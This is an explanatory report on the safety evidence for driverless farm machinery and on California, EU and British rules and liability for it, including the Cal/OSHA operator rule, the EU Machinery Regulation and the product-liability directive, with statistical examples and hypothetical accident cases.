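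Farm machinery has no comparable record. Agri-Pulse reports that the committee advising Cal/OSHA's standards board found almost no hard data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in California or abroad. The main reason is that accident reporting systems don't distinguish autonomous tractors from conventional ones. An autonomous tractor that ran somebody over might be recorded only as a "tractor". The shortage of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

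According to Shutske, the American system for classifying workplace injuries has only recently changed to cover incidents with farm robots and autonomous machines. The new codes will help identify future accidents if whoever fills in the form knows which mode the machine was in, but they won't identify past ones.

California had also hoped to learn from a trial of Monarch tractors, which it allowed to work without drivers under an experimental permit. Board members and agency staff complained that the trial had produced too little data, but Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* points out that the agency had set the data requirements itself. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*, Cal/OSHA's chief dismissed the trial because no workers had been in the fields while the tractors operated. Her objection was reasonable, since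 a trial in an empty field can show that a tractor stays on its route but not that it would stop for a farmworker.

The committee was to rely on data that was nationally recognised, peer reviewed or validated by a third party, according to slides from the Cal/OSHA Standards Board. Olds College's paper might meet that standard, unlike a dealer's podcast, but it is about a different question. Shutske pointed the committee to a Carnegie Mellon study in a Florida orange grove. According to Agri-Pulse, the study confirmed the accuracy of path tracking, obstacle detection and self-monitoring. This evidence is closer to what a regulator needs, although one grove can't represent wheat, vineyards and vegetable crews.

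A state scientist on the committee warned that agencies couldn't filter the amount of data required and that it might be obsolete by the time they had it. Obsolescence is a serious problem for software that changes every few months, because an update can fix the fault behind last year's near misses and introduce another. Each record should at least include the software version, so that analysts can separate old behaviour from new.

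### Accidents called "driverless"

A search for accidents can also turn up machines that were not autonomous. SafetyNow's *Driverless Tractor Safety Fatality File* reproduces a news report from Kansas about a "driverless" Allis-Chalmers 190 that hit a pickup truck and a 73-year-old man, who died. That model dates from the 1960s, so this was almost certainly an ordinary tractor that moved with nobody aboard.

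The TractorByNet forum thread *Remote-control tractor kills farm laborer* discusses a news story from New Zealand. The country's workplace regulator said the worker had been drinking and had ignored instructions. A forum is a weak source for the details, but it matters that the tractor was under remote control and not autonomous, because the accident then raises questions about what the operator could see rather than what software detected.

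Neither death is evidence of how safe or unsafe autonomous tractors are. There is little more evidence from construction, since Bedrock gave project sizes but no safety record when it announced its driverless excavators.

### What mining collisions can teach

Shutske names mining and construction as the closest comparisons for farm autonomy. Mines have run driverless haul trucks for well over a decade, and regulators have investigated some of the collisions.

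In August 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart with a human driver, and the two collided. The state's mines regulator found that the cart's driver had not been fully aware of where the truck would turn. It also faulted how the mine managed changes to the roads in the truck's control system. The causes therefore included poor planning and communication as well as the truck's failure to stop in time.

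The same mistake could happen on a farm. In the wheat-harvest scenes by Felske and colleagues, people drive grain carts around an autonomous combine. If the supervisor changes the combine's route and a cart driver doesn't hear about it, the two machines could collide even if both are working properly.

The comparison with mines has limits. Mines train the people they admit and fit their vehicles with equipment that shows the trucks where they are, but a person walking a dog across a field carries no such equipment. Haul trucks also follow mapped roads, so investigating a haul truck collision is of little help in understanding how well a machine detects a person in standing crop. Investigating a single collision can identify its causes, but calculating a collision rate also requires the total hours worked by all the trucks.

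### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a company says that its tractors have never seriously hurt anyone. How much this proves depends on how long they have worked. If serious accidents happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours is

P(no accidents) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of happening. Setting that chance, e^(−λn), to 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the data are evidence against it.

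If a hundred tractors each work 300 hours in a year without a serious accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3/30,000, or one per 10,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 30,000 hours is too few to show that. At the upper bound, the fleet would average three serious accidents a year and still have a one-in-20 chance of having none in a given year.

| Hours without a serious accident | Equivalent | 95% upper bound |
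|---|---|---|
| 960 | RDO's 2025 acreage, at 13.5 acres an hour | One per 320 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 tractors for 300 hours each | One per 10,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1,000 tractors for 300 hours each | One per 100,000 hours |
| 30 million | 100,000 tractors for 300 hours each | One per 10 million hours |

If the 100 tractors had one serious accident in their 30,000 hours, the upper bound on the accident rate would rise from one per 10,000 hours to about one per 6,300, a smaller change than people might expect. The public reaction would probably be much larger, as Shutske warns.

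The formula also holds only if the rate stays constant and accidents are independent. A faulty update could make every tractor in a fleet more dangerous on the same day. Hours logged before the update would then be weak evidence of the risk after it.

Counting encounters with people tests the perception system better. If somebody comes near one of the 100 tractors once every 50 hours, 30,000 hours include only 600 encounters. Even if the system missed nobody, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3/600, or one person in 200. If engineers staged 3,000 encounters with dummies, which would take 300 hours at ten an hour, and the system missed none, the bound would fall to one in 1,000, at least for the poses, crops and weather tested. Igino Cafiero of Deere told the California committee that simulation could add to field data. Simulation can cover many more scenes, but the realism of details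 such as dust clouds depends on its designers.

Encounters would accumulate much faster on busy construction sites. The earlier excavator example assumed 40 approaches a day and one miss per 100,000 approaches. To support that miss rate, a company would need 300,000 approaches without a miss, which 100 excavators would reach in 75 working days. It would also need an independent way to notice misses, such as a second set of cameras, because an excavator can't log people it fails to detect.

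### The comparison with conventional machines

Conventional machines are not very safe either. WorkSafe Queensland's *Worker crushed by tractor* says that tractors have been involved in more deaths than any other rural machinery. It describes a 2022 accident in which a man was crushed after he apparently fell or climbed from a moving tractor. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* describes a worker in 1991 who got down from a slowly moving tractor to clear a rock from its path. He tripped, and the wheel ran over him. In California, where the rules require an operator at the controls, a tomato harvester ran over and killed a 21-year-old labourer in 2021, according to the state's Department of Public Health.

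These cases show how people get hurt but not how often. American farming, forestry and fishing together have about 20 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, or one per 10 million working hours if each person works 2,000 hours a year. This is only a rough guide to the death rate for tractors, because it also covers logging, fishing and road crashes. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous tractors kill no more often than this, a company would need 30 million hours of operation without a death. A fleet of 100 tractors, each working 300 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach that total.

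Less severe events happen often enough to measure. If tractors hit something once every 1,000 hours, the same fleet would have about 30 collisions in its first year, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. A manufacturer could then see whether an update had halved the rate. Tracking minor collisions helps with safety only if they share causes with serious ones. A tractor that often clips fence posts may have a mapping problem that doesn't affect whether it detects people.

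When the cab is empty, nobody can fall out of it, jump from it or die in it if the tractor rolls over. Larry Jacobs, a California vegetable grower, told the board that machines that spray by themselves also keep workers away from pesticides. A count of collisions would not include that benefit.

People still have to attach implements, clear blockages and walk out to stopped machines, so a fair comparison should include injuries during those jobs. It should also report harm to workers and to passers-by separately. Autonomy could reduce total deaths by taking drivers out of danger while increasing deaths among people on foot, and a single accident rate would show only the improvement.

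## Safety rules on where the operator must be

California's regulators have argued for years, with few accident figures to work from, about where a person must be while a farm machine is moving. Section 3441(b) of Title 8 of the state's Code of Regulations requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. The requirement dates from 1977, according to Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, enforces it, and the separate Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board can change it.

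California's rule on where the operator must be (Title 8, section 3441) was meant to prevent rollovers and injuries to workers who jumped off moving machines, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. The full rule, reproduced in Berg's (2019) *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, allows the operator to be in the driver's seat or elsewhere on the machine with the controls beside them.

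One exception lets the operator get off. It covers machines whose wheels follow a furrow, and it has four conditions:

- The operator has a good view of the machine's course and of any employees nearby.
- The brake and throttle are within easy reach.
- The operator is no more than 10 feet (3 metres) from the controls and doesn't have to climb to reach them.
- The machine travels at no more than 2 mph (3.2 km/h).

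The speed and distance limits depend on each other. If the operator needs two seconds to reach the brake, a machine at 2 mph moves 1.8 metres in that time, while a tillage tractor at 12 mph would move almost 11 metres.

### Two petitions and a variance

In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, an American trade group, asked the board for another exception. It would have let autonomous machines run with nobody aboard as long as the farm followed the manufacturer's instructions, so each manufacturer would in effect have written its own safety conditions.

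Cal/OSHA asked the association for eight kinds of information, including a sample of those instructions, where such machines were in commercial use, and any injury data. The association supplied none of it, explaining that the data did not exist and that no machine yet complied with ISO 18497, the farm-machinery standard. Agency staff also visited Stavros Vougioukas, who develops farm robots at the University of California, Davis. He doubted that the sensors of the time would reliably prevent an injury if a worker fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. Berg, a deputy chief at Cal/OSHA, recommended that the board deny the petition.

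The staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board were more open to the idea. Under a proposed decision, the board would have set up an advisory committee to discuss definitions, training, hacking and how to keep workers away from machines that run in isolation. But the board denied the petition and later also refused requests for a committee, Agri-Pulse reports.

Monarch, a Californian maker of electric tractors, then petitioned the board to remove the operator requirement. Monarch was already running driverless tractors under an experimental variance, a permit to depart from a safety rule while collecting evidence. In June 2022 the board rejected this petition too, by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). Two members with union ties criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trials.

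The board also refused to appoint a committee until it had more data from the Monarch trial, which could last until 2027, Agri-Pulse reported. That data was unlikely to settle the matter, because Cal/OSHA's main worry in 2019 had been workers on foot, and the trial took place in fields without any.

Any company can apply for a variance, but by late 2025 only Monarch had completed the process. Agtonomy, which makes a driverless platform for farm machines, had applied in January 2025.

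### Fields without workers

The state's position began to change in 2024. Joseph Alioto became chair of the board in June, and in August Cal/OSHA sent the board a memo on driverless machines. Under the memo, farms may use these machines only if no workers are in the "zone of danger".

Agri-Pulse described the memo as the agency officially dropping its opposition, but the practical change may have been small. According to ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation* (2018), Cal/OSHA already interpreted the rule as applying only when workers were in the field. Berg's evaluation four months later stated that the rule did not permit self-driving equipment, without mentioning that limit. A farmer who read both could reasonably have been unsure whether the rule applied in an empty field, so the memo was useful even if it only confirmed Cal/OSHA's earlier interpretation.

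It helps some farms much more than others. Tillage rarely needs anyone on foot, so a grain grower can usually meet the condition. Lettuce and broccoli crews walk beside the machines during harvest, so those farms still need an operator at the controls.

The memo also makes the employer responsible for knowing where the workers are, so the farm needs a way to tell its crews which fields to avoid and to confirm that they have left. Because this is a workplace rule, the condition covers only workers, although someone walking a dog across the field faces the same danger from the tractor.

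### The four options of 2025

On 21 November 2024, the board ordered its staff to set up an advisory committee. Amalia Neidhardt, the safety engineer who chaired it, called the first meeting for 26 March 2025. Her invitation, *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting*, enclosed papers by safety researchers, including one on closing the "regulatory gap" in California. The committee met three times and watched a field demonstration in Salinas. Staff then gave the board a report with four options, which Agri-Pulse summarised.

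| Option | What it would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, low-powered, slow machines could work in fields with people | Ordinary tractors stay out |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver aboard, or an observer nearby, during tests; loosely based on California's stages for self-driving cars | One person per machine removes the labour saving |
| Approval before sale | Cal/OSHA reviews every autonomous machine before commercial use and gets prompt reports of accidents and near misses | The agency may not have enough staff |
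| No new rule | The present rule, the memo and the variances all stay | Crews and driverless machines remain apart |

Small, slow machines have less kinetic energy than large, fast ones and stop in a shorter distance. A 500 kg robot at 2 mph has about 200 joules, while a 12-tonne tractor at 12 mph has about 170,000. With the half-second delay and braking rate assumed earlier for Deere's tractor, the robot stops in 65 cm and the tractor in almost 10 metres. But a heavy machine can kill even at low speed, as the 1991 death under a slowly moving tractor wheel showed.

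Approval before sale is the only option that makes near-miss reports compulsory, and no one on the committee had that information. It would also raise the question of which software updates need a new review. Farms would wait months for fixes if every update needed one, but without any reviews, machines in use would gradually diverge from the version Cal/OSHA had approved.

### Growers and manufacturers

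Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau, which represents growers, calls autonomous vehicles "the ultimate engineering control". In Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, he argues that taking the operator off the machine eliminates the hazard altogether. He is right about the hazards of 1977, such as operators jumping from tractors, but removing the driver does not protect people on foot. Cal/OSHA now relies on the rule to protect them, which was not its original purpose.

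The rule is also poorly suited to the newer purpose of protecting people on foot. It specifies where an operator must be, but not how reliably a person or system must detect a worker in front of the wheels. It did not prevent a tomato harvester from running over a labourer in 2021. A rule designed for that purpose would set requirements for detection, speed and distance.

Little also finds it absurd that the ban applies only on farms, when similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. The comparison is only partly fair, because harvest crews spend whole shifts within a few metres of the equipment, whereas someone in a park usually passes a mower once. That difference justifies stricter conditions near crews, but not a ban that farms can avoid only by obtaining a variance.

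In Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture*, Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers' association pointed out that the industry needs data to change the rule, but the rule restricts the trials that would supply the data. He later proposed an interim period in which machines could run while the state collected its own data. Growers can get some of the evidence without risking anyone by staging thousands of encounters with dummies. But only trials among real crews would show how workers behave around the machines, and those trials could start with an observer who has a stop button.

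A ban can also keep people doing a dangerous job. Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?*, describes autonomous machines that fight vine disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of sprays, and says the state code's requirement for human direction is holding them back. Ultraviolet light can also injure people. The 2024 memo seems to allow the machines in an empty vineyard, which suggests that growers with crews in nearby rows lose the most.

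Cal-OSHA Reporter (2025) quotes Tim Bucher, Agtonomy's chief executive, as saying that artificial intelligence now controls and drives machines at least as well as a person and "should be considered an operator". Vougioukas' doubts date from 2019, and perception systems have improved a great deal since then. Redefining "operator" would be a simpler solution, but it would let every machine comply at once, whether its software was excellent or poor, so the board would still need a test to tell them apart.

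Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, told the board that start-ups that raise money every 18 months would go out of business if they had to wait a year or more for permits. Miiller expected hundreds of applications from dozens of manufacturers. Both points are good arguments for fixed deadlines and for reviewing a model once instead of farm by farm, but they have little bearing on how much risk a farmworker should face.

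### Unions and safety researchers

According to Agri-Pulse, Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers told the board that without a human safety operator on the tractor, the risk to workers in front of or behind it is very significant. She also asked what happens when a sensor breaks, when eight tractors stop at once, or when the remote operator needs the bathroom.

Eight stopped tractors are more a nuisance than a danger. A broken sensor is more serious, because the software may miss things without detecting the failure, and a person aboard can sometimes see what the cameras can't. If the software missed one person in 1,000 and a watchful operator caught nine of every ten misses, only one person in 10,000 would go unnoticed. The gain would be smaller in practice, since dust or tall crop blocks both views, and people who watch a reliable machine for hours stop watching closely.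 The operator would also face the dangers of riding in the seat, which the 1977 rule was meant to reduce. Having an operator aboard may be worthwhile near a harvest crew, but in an empty field it would protect only an occasional trespasser.

Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers, who sat on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses. Growers would have little reason to object in principle, since they also complain about the lack of data.

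Shutske, the Wisconsin safety specialist, and other experts want several layers of protection: design standards, a black box that records near misses, geofences, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance review for models that will operate near people. Limiting the review to those models would address much of Miiller's worry about capacity, because a tractor that only tills empty fields would not need one. Berg saw another layer of protection for workers at a mushroom farm where a vehicle had killed a worker in 2018. People on foot wore receivers that set off alarms for both them and the driver. The receivers work even when leaves hide the wearer, but they protect only people who wear them.

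This combination looks the most sensible of the current proposals. It permits the low-risk work now and lets the agency spend its time on machines that share a field with people.

### A failed compromise and a new meeting

According to California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026), employers and legislative leaders had agreed on wording that would have allowed autonomous farm equipment across the state. Farms would have had to report its use, any injuries or incidents, and any workers it displaced. The legislature passed Assembly Bill 187 without this wording on 31 August 2026. The Farm Bureau, which is a party to the dispute, attributes the omission to labour opposition and says California is still the only state with such a ban. There is no equivalent federal ban.

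The requirement to report displaced workers shows that the dispute was always about jobs as well as safety. Drivers who expect to lose their jobs would still worry even if the perception system worked perfectly.

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board then scheduled an all-day online meeting with stakeholders for 1 December 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists this as a first meeting, with the regulations to be revised still "TBD". No account of the discussion seems to have appeared in the days since. An advisory meeting can't change the rule, so section 3441(b) still applies.

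### The European supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery specifies what a remote supervisor's equipment must do, but sets no maximum distance between the supervisor and the machine. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which the machine performs all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator".

To protect people, the machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. A tractor's software boundary would hardly count as an enclosure, since anyone can walk across it, so most field machines will depend on detection.

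Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function. The requirements for it are in section 3.2.4 of Annex III:

- **Information.** The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and an alert to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that needs intervention.
- **Commands.** The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
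- **Conditions.** Those commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
- **Inactive supervision.** If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The list of commands is short, and approving a restart is clearly on it. Tapping "bypass from left", as in Tener and Lanir's design, means choosing a route, which seems to go beyond a start command. Changing the tillage depth by phone doesn't obviously fit either, unless the manufacturer can show that it isn't part of the supervisory function. Anyone who steers the machine from a distance is a "driver" under the Regulation, and different requirements apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time, much like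 the heartbeat described earlier.

The last item on the list could cause the most trouble in practice. Supervision is "non permanent" by definition, so a farmer need not watch the screen constantly, but the function must stay active all the time. If a lost phone signal makes it inactive, a machine could not use a buffer like AgXeed's. A manufacturer might argue that the function is still active while the machine waits to reconnect, but a supervisor who can't receive alerts can do little to supervise the machine. The wording doesn't settle the question.

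The Regulation also requires the control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving orders. A restart command therefore can't replace detection. Sabanto's 60-second override would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

### Tractors, excavators and the AI Act

An ordinary farm tractor may fall outside all of these requirements. The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors that come under Regulation 167/2013, the EU's approval law for farm and forestry vehicles, and the parts and systems designed for them. It still covers machinery mounted on those tractors, purpose-built field robots that do not qualify as tractors, and excavators.

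Adding an autonomy retrofit kit to an excavator is a "substantial modification" if the original manufacturer did not plan for the change and it creates a new hazard that needs protective devices and a changed safety control system. Whoever carries out the modification, such as a contractor, takes on a manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Its relation to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, changed in the summer of 2026. A vision system that detects people could have come under both laws, and its manufacturer might have had to prove conformity twice. On 16 June, the European Parliament adopted its position on an amendment (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into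 force on 27 July, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP.

Under the amendment, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's provisions on AI embedded in other products will apply from the same date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German safety and standardisation body. Tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013 were already on the AI Act's list of products without direct obligations.

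There could therefore be a gap of up to a year and a half. A robot sold in the spring of 2027 will have to detect people and give its supervisor a proper view, but specific requirements for the AI that detects them may not exist yet. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology.

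### Which documents bind

ISO 18497 is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. In the EU, when the Commission cites a standard as harmonised, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may still choose another method, but has to show that it meets those requirements.

California's growers want the board to go further and allow any machine that meets international standards. This would give ISO's text legal force in the state, but the benefit would be limited because the text lacks numerical requirements. The board's staff noted in 2019 that the 2018 edition had no "specific benchmarks", and the 2024 edition still doesn't require a particular detection rate.

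Britain relies more on guidance for the people who use the machines. In 2023 its national standards body, BSI, published BS 8646, a code of practice for autonomous machines in agriculture and horticulture. A farm can depart from the code without breaking the law. The binding duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and other people as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty covers passers-by, whom California's rule leaves out. The drawback is that a farmer may not learn whether the precautions were enough until an inspector or a court looks at them.

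| | Manufacturer | Employer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3441(b) | No duty under this section | Keep an operator at the controls, or keep workers out of the zone of danger | Not a recognised substitute for the operator |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Build in detection and supervision; describe the working areas and danger zones in the instructions | Duties come from national rules on using machinery at work | A defined role, but the duties come from workplace law and the employer |
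| Britain | Product-safety law | The 1974 Act, with BS 8646 as guidance | As an employee, take reasonable care of others |

The European Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to make a careless restart difficult, and the Californian rule requires the employer to make sure that no restart happens near a worker. Neither gives the remote supervisor a list of personal duties, so what the supervisor must check will depend mostly on the employer's instructions, which are worth writing down.

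### A stopped tractor 20 kilometres away

Suppose a driverless tractor stops at dusk because its software has detected something that may be a person. Its supervisor is at home, 20 km away, looking at an image on a phone.

In California, the stationary tractor complies with section 3441(b), which applies only to machines in motion. But if the figure is a worker who is still in the zone of danger, the tractor may not restart without an operator at its controls. The supervisor is 20 km away, and the only exception for an operator on the ground allows a distance of at most 10 feet from the controls. The rule doesn't recognise live video as a substitute, however good it is.

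The 2024 memo allows the tractor to continue without anyone aboard if the supervisor can establish that no worker is in the zone. Phoning the crew's foreman might establish this more reliably than looking at the image again. If some workers can't be accounted for, someone has to drive to the field and check. At 60 km/h the drive takes 20 minutes, in which a person could walk 1.7 km, so an empty row on arrival doesn't prove that the alarm was false. If the figure in the image turns out to be a neighbour with a dog, the memo's condition was not breached, because it covers only workers, but restarting the tractor beside them would still be unwise.

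In the EU, where the operator must be depends first on the type of vehicle. The supervisory requirements above don't apply to a tractor under Regulation 167/2013, so the farm has to consult that law and national workplace rules. For a field robot sold after 20 January 2027, the supervisor may restart it from 20 km away, but only if they have a view of its movement and working area and its protective devices are working.

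Still pictures from the moment of the stop probably wouldn't be enough, nor would live video from the front camera alone. Video from all sides would come much closer, as long as no camera was covered in dust, since a blocked camera may mean the detection system isn't fully operational. If the phone then lost its signal, the robot would have to stay where it was.

A restart that meets all these conditions could still be a mistake if tall wheat hides the person from every camera. The employer's instructions should therefore be stricter than the Regulation and require a visit to the machine after such a stop in standing crop, however far away the supervisor is.

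## Who is liable when an unattended machine causes harm

Liability law determines who pays if a machine hurts somebody despite the safety rules. When nobody was in the cab, a court may have to consider the liability of a farmer who was 20 km away, a reviewer who saw only pictures, and the companies that designed, sold and fitted the equipment.

### Negligence, defects and employers

A person is negligent if they owe somebody reasonable care, fail to take it and cause harm as a result. A farmer who starts a driverless tractor in a field without telling the crew working there has probably been negligent. An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if it chose and trained them well.

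In most of the United States, an injured employee receives workers' compensation without having to prove fault, and in return generally can't sue the employer. Compensation covers medical costs and part of the lost wages but not pain and suffering, so a badly hurt worker has good reason to look for another company to sue. Some states don't require small farms to carry this coverage, and workers on those farms may be able to sue the farmer.

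Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, explains how American law treats cars that share the driving with a person. The manufacturer and the retailer can both be liable if a defect makes the product unreasonably dangerous and causes the harm. There are three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect.** The product departs from its own specification, like a tractor that left the factory with a loose camera.
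- **Design defect.** A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- **Warning defect.** Better instructions or warnings would have reduced it.

Software errors usually count as design defects because every copy contains the same code. The injured person then has to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. In some states, a jury may infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally points to one. Other states, including Texas, require the injured person to identify what went wrong, which is difficult with a neural network.

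### Europe's new rules, from next week

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product-liability rules. It covers all movable goods, including the tractors that the Machinery Regulation leaves out, and treats software as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

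The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which left products sold on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. A tractor sold last year stays under the 1985 rules. Both regimes will apply in parallel for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

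Each member state also has to pass its own law by 9 December, and many will be late. By late summer, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An injured person normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so courts in the late countries will have to apply their existing law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

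Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, which excludes damage to property used solely for work. If a driverless tractor wrecks a neighbouring farm's trailer, that farm has to rely on national law.

### One accident, five possible defendants

Suppose a driverless tractor is tilling stubble at dusk. It stops for a farm employee who is kneeling to mend an irrigation pipe and sends five pictures to a remote reviewer, who mistakes him for a tarpaulin and lets the tractor continue. The tractor crushes the employee's leg. The farmer, who is at home, had not told him that the tractor would be running. The reviewer works for a contractor hired by the tractor's manufacturer. A dealer sold the tractor, and another company made the cultivator it was pulling.

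The farmer was probably negligent in not warning the worker. But because the farmer is also the employer, workers' compensation would prevent the worker from suing in most states. Germany's statutory accident insurance has a similar effect. If the tractor had hit a neighbour instead, the neighbour could sue the farmer for the same mistake.

**The reviewer's employer** faces the most direct negligence claim. A company that agrees to check pictures for people probably owes reasonable care to anyone near the machine. If one picture clearly shows a boot, the reviewer should have refused the restart, and the employer is responsible for that mistake. If the shape is ambiguous in all five pictures, the better claim may be that the employer itself was negligent, for example by setting a time target that discouraged reviewers from answering "unclear". The manufacturer isn't automatically responsible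 for an independent contractor's negligence, but it may be if it controlled how the reviewers worked.

Under the Directive, the worker might not have to prove that the reviewer was careless. A "related service" is a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. It counts as a component, so its provider can be strictly liable. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives the navigation service in an autonomous vehicle as an example. Remote review partly fits the definition, because the tractor couldn't resume after such a stop without it. But the failure here was in a person's judgement, and Matheson notes that services in general remain outside the rules. No court can have decided this yet. If remote review doesn't count as a related service, the worker still has an ordinary negligence claim under national law.

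**The manufacturer** will argue that the tractor stopped as it should and a person then overruled it. The worker can reply that the restart procedure is part of the design. For example, the tractor could creep at one metre a second for the first 25 metres after every remote restart, which would take about 20 seconds longer than driving at full speed. At the earlier example's 3.6 false stops a day, this would add about 85 minutes over a 70-day season, or roughly $140 if an hour of tractor time is worth $100. If an injury like this costs $1 million, the slow start would pay for itself by preventing one injury in every 7,000 tractor-seasons. Nobody has the accident data to say whether it would, but the low cost makes the worker's argument plausible.

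Warning reviewers to look carefully might not be enough. Robertson cites the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which manufacturers should choose a safer design over a warning that leaves a significant risk. But if the worker was completely hidden and no available design would have detected him, there may be no defect. Robertson calls this a liability gap, and the injured person bears the loss.

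**The dealer** can be strictly liable in the United States as the seller, although many states protect sellers that did nothing wrong. In Europe, a distributor is liable under the Directive only if it fails to identify the manufacturer, importer or its own supplier within a month of a request. AgriNews reports that either the farmer or the dealer can install Deere's camera kits. Whoever mounts a camera at the wrong angle may be negligent.

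**The implement maker** has the best defence, since the cultivator worked properly. That would change if the maker had given the tractor's software the wrong width for the cultivator, so that one end passed through ground the tractor had not checked. With Deere's present system there is no separate implement maker to sue, because Deere also makes all the compatible tillage tools.

### How the parties split the bill

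Suppose the worker's damages are $1 million. A jury assigns 40% of the fault to the manufacturer, 30% to the reviewer's employer, 20% to the farmer and 10% to the worker, who had told nobody where he was going. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, and the farmer's share counts even though the worker can't sue the farmer, the worker recovers $700,000 in court.

Robertson shows that the effect of an injured person's own fault on compensation varies by state. Iowa reduces a product-liability award for that fault, while Nebraska doesn't. Some states also bar recovery entirely if the person's share of the fault is too large.

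In Europe, if the tractor was defective, the worker could claim the whole amount from the manufacturer, less any reduction for his own fault. With the same shares, that would be €900,000 of €1 million. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability to him by blaming the reviewer or the farmer, though it may try to recover money from them afterwards under national law. The worker therefore doesn't have to sue everyone or bear the loss if one of them can't pay.

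### Changing one fact

**The boundary is out of date.** Suppose the irrigation pipe went in after the farmer mapped the field, and the farmer never redrew the map to exclude the strip around it. This strengthens the case against the farmer. Todd Janzen, an American farm lawyer, predicted this kind of "blame-game", in which the manufacturer blames the farmer's set-up and the farmer blames the design. He was right that both could have a case. Fields change every season, so a manufacturer can foresee that maps will go out of date and could have the software prompt for confirmation before each job. The old map also doesn't excuse the reviewer, who had pictures of the actual field.

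**The farmer misses an alert.** Suppose the tractor also sent a picture to the farmer, who would have recognised the worker's jacket but had silenced the phone. The farmer's mistake matters only if there was time to prevent the restart. If the reviewer answered after 23 seconds, as Deere's reviewers did on average, the farmer could easily have been too late, having first to find the phone, open the picture and understand it. If the tractor had waited ten minutes for the farmer's approval and then started without it, the design would be the bigger problem. If the alert never reached the phone, silencing it made no difference.

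Suppose the manufacturer updated the software the night before the accident. The new version stopped for the worker but ignored him when the machine restarted with the reviewer's approval, whereas the old version would have stopped again. In an American court, the old version would be strong evidence that a safer design was available, because the manufacturer had already been using it. In Europe, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to provide an update needed for safety.

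That only helps the worker if the Directive applies. A product sold before the deadline may come under the new rules if it is substantially modified or updated, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The Directive uses the threshold in safety law for what counts as a substantial modification. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product and also changes or increases the hazard. An update that let a supervised tractor work alone might qualify.

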